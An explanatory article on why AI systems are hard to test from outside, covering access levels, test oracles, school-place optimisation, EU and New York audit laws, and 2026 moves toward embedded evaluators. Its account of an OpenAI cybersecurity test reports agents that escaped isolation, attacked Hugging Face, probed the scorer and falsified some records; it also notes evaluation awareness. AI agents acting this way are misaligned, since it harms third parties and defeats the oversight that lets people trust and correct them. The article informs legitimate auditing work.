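# Why AI systems are hard to test from outside, and how to check an algorithm that solves an optimisation problem

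## What is an outside tester of an AI system trying to find out?

An outside tester of an AI system is a person or organisation that examines the system but neither built it nor runs it. The system may be a chatbot, a program that scores hospital patients' risk of falling ill, or one that assigns children to schools. Testers include government institutes, universities, specialist firms, charities and newspapers. Nine countries and the European Union have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes outside evaluators as "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

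An outside tester faces two separate difficulties. The tester may not have access to the system or to its data and records. Even with full access, the tester may have no way to tell whether the system's answer is right.

### Who tests, and for whom

In internal testing, the developer tests its own system. In commissioned testing, an outside body tests it under an agreement with the developer. In independent testing, the tester has no contract with the developer. Regulators work this way, and so do most journalists and academics.

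The terms for these arrangements are inconsistent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the three kinds of auditor internal, external and third-party, while *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) refers to first-, second- and third-party audits. *AI auditing* (2024) counts anyone with a contract as an internal auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a hired consultant's work a "third party" audit, although it may not count as external because the company pays for it. Readers therefore need to know who hired the auditor to understand what "third-party audit" means.

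A tester also needs more than freedom from a contract to be independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require that evaluators use their own judgement about methods and results, and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever lends them computers and model access. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and have the institutional footing to keep going over time. Their opening case is Kenya's AI safety institute, which joined an international exercise on AI agents in 2025. Its staff wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model, so it is unclear from the record whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

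### Why the developer's own tests do not settle the matter

Developers know their systems better than anyone else does, and large developers test theirs at length, but they have an interest in the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the company which decides whether a system is too risky to release is also racing its competitors, and that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign it off early. A close-knit team also has blind spots, even when its members are honest. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

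Even if a company has tested honestly and missed nothing, the public has only the company's word for it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who do not regard such audits as credible. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details are confidential for good reason and most readers could not interpret them. The companies partly accept the case for outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, says that, "where appropriate", outside assessments can help to confirm safety claims and can bring in methods and expertise from elsewhere.

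An outside tester may find that a system performs worse than its maker reported. Epic Systems, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, supplies a score for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The usual measure of such a score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a random patient who developed sepsis above a random patient who did not. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three outside studies of 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. At the hospital where the score did worst, it was 0.54. They could pool results for five Epic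 scores, and for three of these the pooled result fell below the range Epic had reported.

None of this suggests that Epic cheated. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest other causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, including the score's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that relies on the order can do well in the developer's test without giving the ward any new warning. Epic rebuilt the score and reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 at four American health systems. (Those health systems use the score, so the researchers are more independent of its development than of its use.) Outside tests can also support a developer's figures, and a hospital has better reason to believe the second set now that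 someone other than the seller has produced similar ones.

### Four questions, four kinds of evidence

"Does it work?" is too vague a question to test. A tester usually has one of four narrower questions to answer.

An outside tester is trying to find out whether the system does what its maker claims. Brundage and colleagues call confirming a specific claim "verification" and measuring what a system or a company is like "evaluation". An assessment may involve either or both. They use "audit" to mean a systematic assessment by a qualified party that lets other people rely on the result. The evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. Verifying an AUROC requires data on patients and their later diagnoses, while verifying how much computing power went into training a model requires the company's records, because questioning the finished model will not reveal it.

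A tester who wants to know whether a system is safe is looking for dangerous behaviour that may not exist. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible errors: a false negative, where the tester misses a dangerous ability, and a false positive, where the tester overestimates the danger. One clear failure proves that a system can fail, but a hundred clean trials don't prove that it can't, so the value of a clean result depends on how hard and how cleverly the tester looked. There is also no agreed definition of safety to test against. Much safety research assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) puts it.

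A tester may want to know whether the system is fair. This requires comparing groups of people, using data on who belongs to each group and what happened to them. The tester also has to choose a definition of fairness, and the result can depend on that choice. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it had a higher rate of false positives, meaning people marked as likely to reoffend who did not, among Black defendants. The tool's developer replied that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how a fairness-auditing program confirmed both claims. More data would not have settled the disagreement, because the two sides had measured different things.

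An outside tester may be trying to find out whether a system meets a rule, in which case much of the evidence is in documents. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. In some cases, a body appointed by a member state carries out the assessment, which Verma and colleagues describe as checking technical documents and risk-management procedures along with testing. How useful the result is depends on the rule, since a system can satisfy every clause and still make poor predictions, or be safe and accurate but fail because its maker kept no logs.

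### What the tester can see

Testers sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester supplies inputs and sees outputs, such as by typing questions to a chatbot and reading its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, for instance the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have used next, which can show that a model that gave a harmless reply came close to giving a harmful one. White-box access lets the tester examine the numerical weights set by training and the activity inside the network as it works on a question, and retrain the model to see what changes.

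Charnock and colleagues define the levels in roughly this way, but usage varies most for the middle level, grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to an investigator who has a system's logs and standing instructions but cannot see the model's internals. A tester's level of access tends to depend on their relation to the company. In the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and academics and civil society groups have only black-box access. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in September 2026 the head of the AI company Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators, outside testers who would work inside a company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Testers also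 need data and computing power, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats as equally important as access.

### How the tester can tell a right answer

In software engineering, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, formally define an oracle D as a function that takes a record *a* of what the tester did to the system and how the system responded, and returns true (acceptable), false or, for some records, nothing. They compare D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if it never passes a wrong answer (D(*a*) implies G(*a*)), and complete if it never rejects a right one (G(*a*) implies D(*a*)).

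Sorting a list is the easy case. When a program has put a list of names into alphabetical order, a tester can check that no name belongs before the one above it, and that the names are the same ones that went in. This oracle is both sound and complete, and a tester can apply it to a short list at a glance. Without the second check, a program that returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order.

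A sepsis score of 30 for one patient can't be judged right or wrong on its own. If the patient stays well, the score has not failed, because most patients with a modest risk do stay well. A tester can judge the score only across a large group of patients, and only later. Wong and colleagues had to follow 227,091 hospital encounters, of which 7,401 met the criteria for sepsis. Those criteria were themselves constructed, and required a worsening of at least two points on a scale of organ failure, close in time to a suspected infection, which the team inferred from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. The researchers also found that catching 60% of cases required a cut-off of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, each of which had tuned the score to its own past patients. With those cut-offs, a score of 30 would raise the alarm at Michigan but not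 at Emory.

### The case of school places

An optimisation problem is the task of finding, among all permitted answers, one that makes a stated quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. The rules that every permitted answer must obey are called constraints. For example, a city that allocates school places might want to minimise the pupils' total distance to school, with the constraints that every pupil gets exactly one school and no school takes more pupils than it has places. Let d(i, j) be the distance from pupil i to school j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if pupil i goes to school j and 0 if not. The city wants to minimise the sum of d(i, j) · x(i, j) over all pupils and schools. For each pupil, the x(i, j) must add up to 1, and for each school, they must add up to no more than its number of places.

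An instance is one case with its actual numbers. In a tiny instance, North School has two places and South School has one.

| Pupil | Distance to North | Distance to South |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 1 km | 2 km |
| Omar | 1 km | 4 km |
| Tove | 2 km | 6 km |

North has only two places, so the three children can't all go there, though that would give the shortest total, 4 km. An answer is feasible if it obeys all the constraints. Only three of the eight possible allocations are feasible, those that send exactly one child to South. The total is 8 km if Tove goes to South, 7 km if Omar goes and 5 km if Ida goes. Sending Ida is optimal, meaning that it is feasible and at least as good as every other feasible answer. A program that searches for an optimal answer is called a solver.

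Ida's parents may well object. She lives as near to North as Omar does, and nearer than Tove. If the city had given North's places to the children who live closest, Ida and Omar would have got them and Tove would have travelled 6 km, giving the worst of the three totals. Somebody has to choose an objective and constraints to represent the real task, and this choice is called a formulation. The City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* decide between competing children by "relative proximity", which takes into account the distance to the child's alternative school. Tove would come first on that principle. The same rules define what is close to home by walking distance, from about two kilometres for the youngest pupils to four for the oldest. Such details matter. In Gothenburg in 2020, a new algorithm gave hundreds of children places in schools miles away, some of them across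 rivers and fjords, according to the newspaper column *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (2026).

Real instances are far larger. In *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries*, Guan, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe working with a school district in North Carolina to redraw 67 boundaries at once for more than 50,000 pupils. Their program assigns each small area of the map to a school, which the children living there attend. The objective combines four aims: short journeys, a mix of richer and poorer pupils in each school, steady routes from elementary to middle to high school, and compact zones. These aims conflict, so each has a weight. The researchers estimated the weights from over 8,000 survey responses and adjusted them because some groups had answered less than others.

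Many public services face problems of the same form. Kidney exchanges take patients whose own donors are incompatible and match them with one another's donors, so that as many patients as possible receive a transplant. Grid operators decide which power plants to run each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost. Lewis and Smith-Miles (2018) designed an algorithm for planning school bus routes, with the main aim of using as few vehicles as possible.

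Such programs are useful for studying testing because they can remove the first difficulty and leave only the second. Guan and colleagues released their framework publicly and built it on an open-source solver, so an outsider can read the objective and every constraint. Once the weights are fixed, any two plans can be ranked by a single number. A tester with one plan can compute its number and confirm that no school is over capacity. Neither check shows whether another plan would have scored better, and there are far too many possible plans to compare one by one. A tester of the sepsis score could wait for the patients' diagnoses, but no later event will show whether a better school map was possible.

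## Does the law help or hinder outside testers?

Outside testers struggle to get access to systems partly for legal reasons. The law lets companies ban, and sometimes sue, people who probe their products without permission. In some places it also gives researchers a right to data or requires companies to hire auditors. How much these rights and requirements help depends largely on who chooses the tester, what the company has to show, and who sees the result.

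### Testing without permission

A tester who has no agreement with a company usually begins by opening an ordinary account, which means accepting the company's terms of service. These include a usage policy that lists what users must not get the system to produce, such as hate speech or disinformation. To find out whether a chatbot will produce hate speech, the tester has to ask it for some, which breaks the terms.

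Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the company could close a tester's account, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

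A company could also sue. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who use a computer without permission or exceed the permission they have. A developer might argue that a prompt written to defeat its safeguards exceeds that permission. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. Some breaches of either law are crimes. Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model withdrew access from users who relied on the model's outputs in intellectual-property lawsuits, which is a problem for anyone testing whether a model copies. Trade secrecy puts testers in less danger, but it lets a company withhold a model's size, design and training data, so a tester who breaks no rule may still learn little.

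Longpre and colleagues mention lawsuits against researchers in computer security and social media, but none in AI. In the closest AI case, the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Fear of a ban can change what researchers study, because losing an account over one project means losing it for all their others. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images, or share their findings with only a few close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do this work, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred.

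They proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow published rules. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it suspended one. Universities or a public body could vet researchers in advance, so that the company would not choose who tests its system.

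Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mainly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins, and Meta and Anthropic kept the final say on who was acting in good faith. Companies also cannot exempt testers from criminal law. Some countries make it a crime to generate certain images whatever the reason, so governments would also need to protect people who test image generators.

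Companies argue that strict terms deter misuse. A researcher and a criminal may type the same request, so a promise not to penalise researchers might also protect the criminal. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on the tester's conduct, judged afterwards, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A company can wait before it sues, but it has to decide whether to stop a suspicious user while the requests are still coming in, when it can't know whether the user will report what they find. Proposals for advance vetting and appeals are meant to address this problem.

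After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained ambiguous. In 2026 Adan and colleagues still listed lost access and legal threats among the risks researchers face, but they cited the 2024 proposal for this and gave no newer cases.

### A right to data in the European Union

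Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. At first it covered mostly social networks, marketplaces and conventional search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. It must give approved researchers access to data and, according to Search Engine Journal, undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the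 EU*, expect many questions about the new status to stay open until the Commission's supervision is under way.

There are two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on the platform, which researchers need in bulk. They apply directly to the company and need not belong to an institution. Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and here a regulator has to approve the researcher first. The Irish regulator explains the procedure in Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025):

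1. The researcher files an application through an online portal, for one platform at a time. It goes to the regulator in the researcher's own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The researcher must show seven things: affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, the source of the funding, the ability to keep the data secure, a need for the data and time period requested, a plan to study "systemic risks" in the EU (such as harm to elections or fundamental rights) and the measures against them, and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.
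2. If the application went to the researcher's own country, the regulator there makes an initial assessment and forwards it. The regulator where the platform is based takes the decision. For most of the largest platforms, this is the Irish one.
3. That regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or to tell the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
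4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.
5. The platform provides the data from a date and in a manner that the regulator sets. It may send files, or the researcher may have to work in a secure computing environment and leave the data there.

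Trade secrecy therefore gives the platform grounds to negotiate, but the regulator decides.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications. They and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect, and for non-public material such as content users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions.

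One of these failures was clerical. The researchers worked full time at universities, but the documents they sent to prove it were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had also not sufficiently justified the data and time frames, shown that they could keep the data secure, or explained what they would publish and how that fitted with data protection. They had prepared the application much as they would a grant proposal, but the regulator needed a case that would stand up in court. Later applicants may do better, because much of the official guidance came out after this team applied. But two members of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot of the procedure, and the application still failed on five counts, so a small charity without a legal department has poor prospects. A journalist with no link to a research organisation can't use this route at all.

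National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access.

Enforcement has gone further on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, the first fine under the Act. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) attribute €40 million of the fine to obstructing researchers. They draw on the Commission's decision, which a US House of Representatives committee had published as evidence of European censorship. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, and X had blocked that group's own attempts to get data.

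For five months after the duty took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Three employees handled the requests part time. X would ask an applicant for more detail on one point and then refuse the application on another. It also turned away researchers based outside the EU. The Commission rejected this because researchers need not live in the EU as long as their research concerns risks there. It told X to provide free access, stop its unlawful refusals and submit a plan by mid-April 2026.

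X's terms of service also banned scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The Commission found that such a ban contradicts Article 40(12). Researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public data without asking first, but a platform that detects them can block them until they show that they qualify. For public data on the largest platforms, European law provides something close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked companies to grant.

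Article 40 also stops the company from choosing its testers. Researchers put themselves forward, and a regulator decides which non-public data the platform must show them. For privacy reasons, the public sees only the published results.

The people whose posts and complaints end up in a researcher's dataset have not agreed to take part. The usual example of the risk is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. X cited data protection when it refused researchers outside the EU, but that argument was weak because X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 or more a month. The argument is much stronger for non-public data. Coimisiún na Meán states that approved researchers may use such data only for the approved project and may not share it with anyone outside the application, including a journal's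 peer reviewers. Another team that wanted to repeat the analysis would have to apply separately. Although they were refused access, Goanta and Iamnitchi accept strict safeguards, and they suggest that research on very sensitive data may need new forms of peer review.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City instead requires companies to hire an auditor, without making them open their data to outsiders. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", programs that score, rank or sort candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

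The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest share of any group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the shares are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

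Missing data can change the result. Suppose another 50 people applied for the same job without stating their sex, and none went through. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or about 0.27, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.53. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for candidates whose sex or race was missing from the data, they found that many of the audited tools could breach the four-fifths rule.

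Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. As a result, the law may cover only one of two employers that use the same program.

This discretion makes it very hard to tell from outside whether anyone is breaking the law. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the web pages of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the law, or might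 have put the report where the students could not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it prevents an investigator from counting the employers that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

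The audits that did appear were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it, so the published results may not show that the tools treat groups alike. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because the fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a poor ratio on a public website could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost much more.

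Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The city did not keep a public collection of the reports, and some employers or auditors overwrote the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address.

The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the review in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made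 to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The employer chooses the auditor, and the law requires only that the auditor have no financial stake in the company or the result. The employer must disclose selection rates and ratios, but not how the tool works. Even the auditor usually can't see the supplier's training data or the program's inner workings. The public can see a summary only if the employer posts one and people can find it.

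### Audits of frontier AI

California and New York already required developers of frontier AI, the industry's term for the most advanced general-purpose models, to publish safety information. In 2026 Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires a yearly audit by an outside body. Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind.

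The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026 by a campaign group that advised on the Illinois bill, describes what the new laws contain. The Illinois law requires the developer, which can open its system to an auditor, to arrange the audit, whereas New York City's law applies to employers that use a tool. The Illinois law also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it every year. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could confirm that it did without establishing that the framework was good enough.

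California has started by regulating the auditors. One law, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organizations", the outside bodies that would check AI developers. Another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or carry out an audit. A register can keep out incompetent auditors, but the more broadly the law defines an audit, the greater the risk that it also shuts out academics and newspapers that test systems uninvited. Virginia's HB 797 goes less far, directing a legislative commission to study the licensing of verification organisations and recommend legislation, which could come before legislators in early 2027. Illinois has made audits compulsory while other states are still deciding who is qualified to do them.

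The main federal framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. OpenAI has backed using the state laws' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists federal bills, executive action, state laws and industry plans among the current proposals for outside assessment.

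These proposals differ on who should do the testing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the same organisation, describes plans for a market of private verifiers, a single independent or semi-independent testing body, a government body that would approve systems before release, and outside testers embedded in AI companies. If developers could choose among private verifiers, they could favour a lenient one, as employers in New York City can. A single testing body would remove that choice, but everyone would depend on the competence of one organisation.

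## What are testers with an agreement allowed to see and publish?

A tester who has an agreement with the developer does not have to worry about being banned or sued. In return, the developer decides what the tester can examine, for how long, and how much of the findings the tester can publish.

Until recently, testers usually got a nearly finished model for a short time, often under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal what they learned without permission. Since launching GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test checkpoints (saved copies of a model from some stage of its training) before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Across the industry, some testers had more than twenty working days, others had less than a week, and some had no access until the model was public.

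Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by corrupting its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where staff use the model, and a tester with access only to the model can't examine those procedures. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Apollo had a stake in the argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

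METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already seen more than the old terms allowed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. An accident at OpenAI then gave outside testers a reason to go on site.

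### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a computer to carry out a task over many steps. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what had happened. The researchers published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

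OpenAI had planned a single visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The researchers' first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, the researchers pointed out that the data were incomplete, and they received a fuller set when they returned on 15 and 16 August. Until that third visit, they had thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages was the name of a project stage, but it was the name of an agent that did much of the organising.

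The agreement set seven questions, on matters such as the order of events, how the agents worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tried to tamper with their own records. OpenAI also fixed the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the report about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's remedy is adequate. OpenAI wrote its own report, partly based on METR's work. METR did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

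The three researchers worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The transcripts were too long for the researchers to read everything in a few days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A program that sorted the messages by subject was so bad at distinguishing two forms of cheating that the researchers merged the two categories. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts the agents had falsified some entries, though only on a small scale.

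These limits weaken some findings more than others. The estimate of the attack's size is fairly secure because it rests on tens of thousands of messages. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, but this conclusion is less secure because it depends on interpreting their written reasoning.

METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model usage and let it run the models at unusually high speed. An outside group without such help could hardly have repeated the analysis, even with the same transcripts.

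OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version and removed some figures, and the researchers paraphrased some of the other passages. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text. The researchers also corrected mistakes and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's other comments, but readers can't tell how much difference those changes made.

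In a footnote, the researchers admit to a pressure that did not come from the agreement. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage a company from calling in outsiders after its next accident. The researchers kept this in mind while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, and write that it "impacted judgment calls we made", but they stand by their substantive claims. Other testers who rely on invitations probably feel similar pressure. It probably affects what a report stresses more than what it asserts, so readers will find it hard to detect or correct for.

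### The promises of September 2026

The attack caused wide public concern about the risks of AI, and the companies responded by promising much greater access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded evaluators with ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

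"Employee-like" can mean many things, and on 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to pin it down in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. No AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
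2. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. A company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
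4. A company should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, signed the letter. People from METR, Transluce and other organisations that do this kind of testing also signed, and these organisations stood to gain from good terms, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The signatories also wanted companies to give broader access to independent researchers, and did not regard embedded evaluators as a substitute for that.

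The companies' next commitment was much vaguer. On 29 September six of them signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Musk's SpaceX. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. "They're going to be policing each other," President Trump told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

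The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed on some with the White House. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

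Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define what qualifications an auditor needs or what independence requires, and has no rules on conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding firm and another could hire the firm that had helped to design its controls, and both would have complied. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. But she is right about the gap, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with their testers show how differently two companies can fill it.

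### METR at Anthropic

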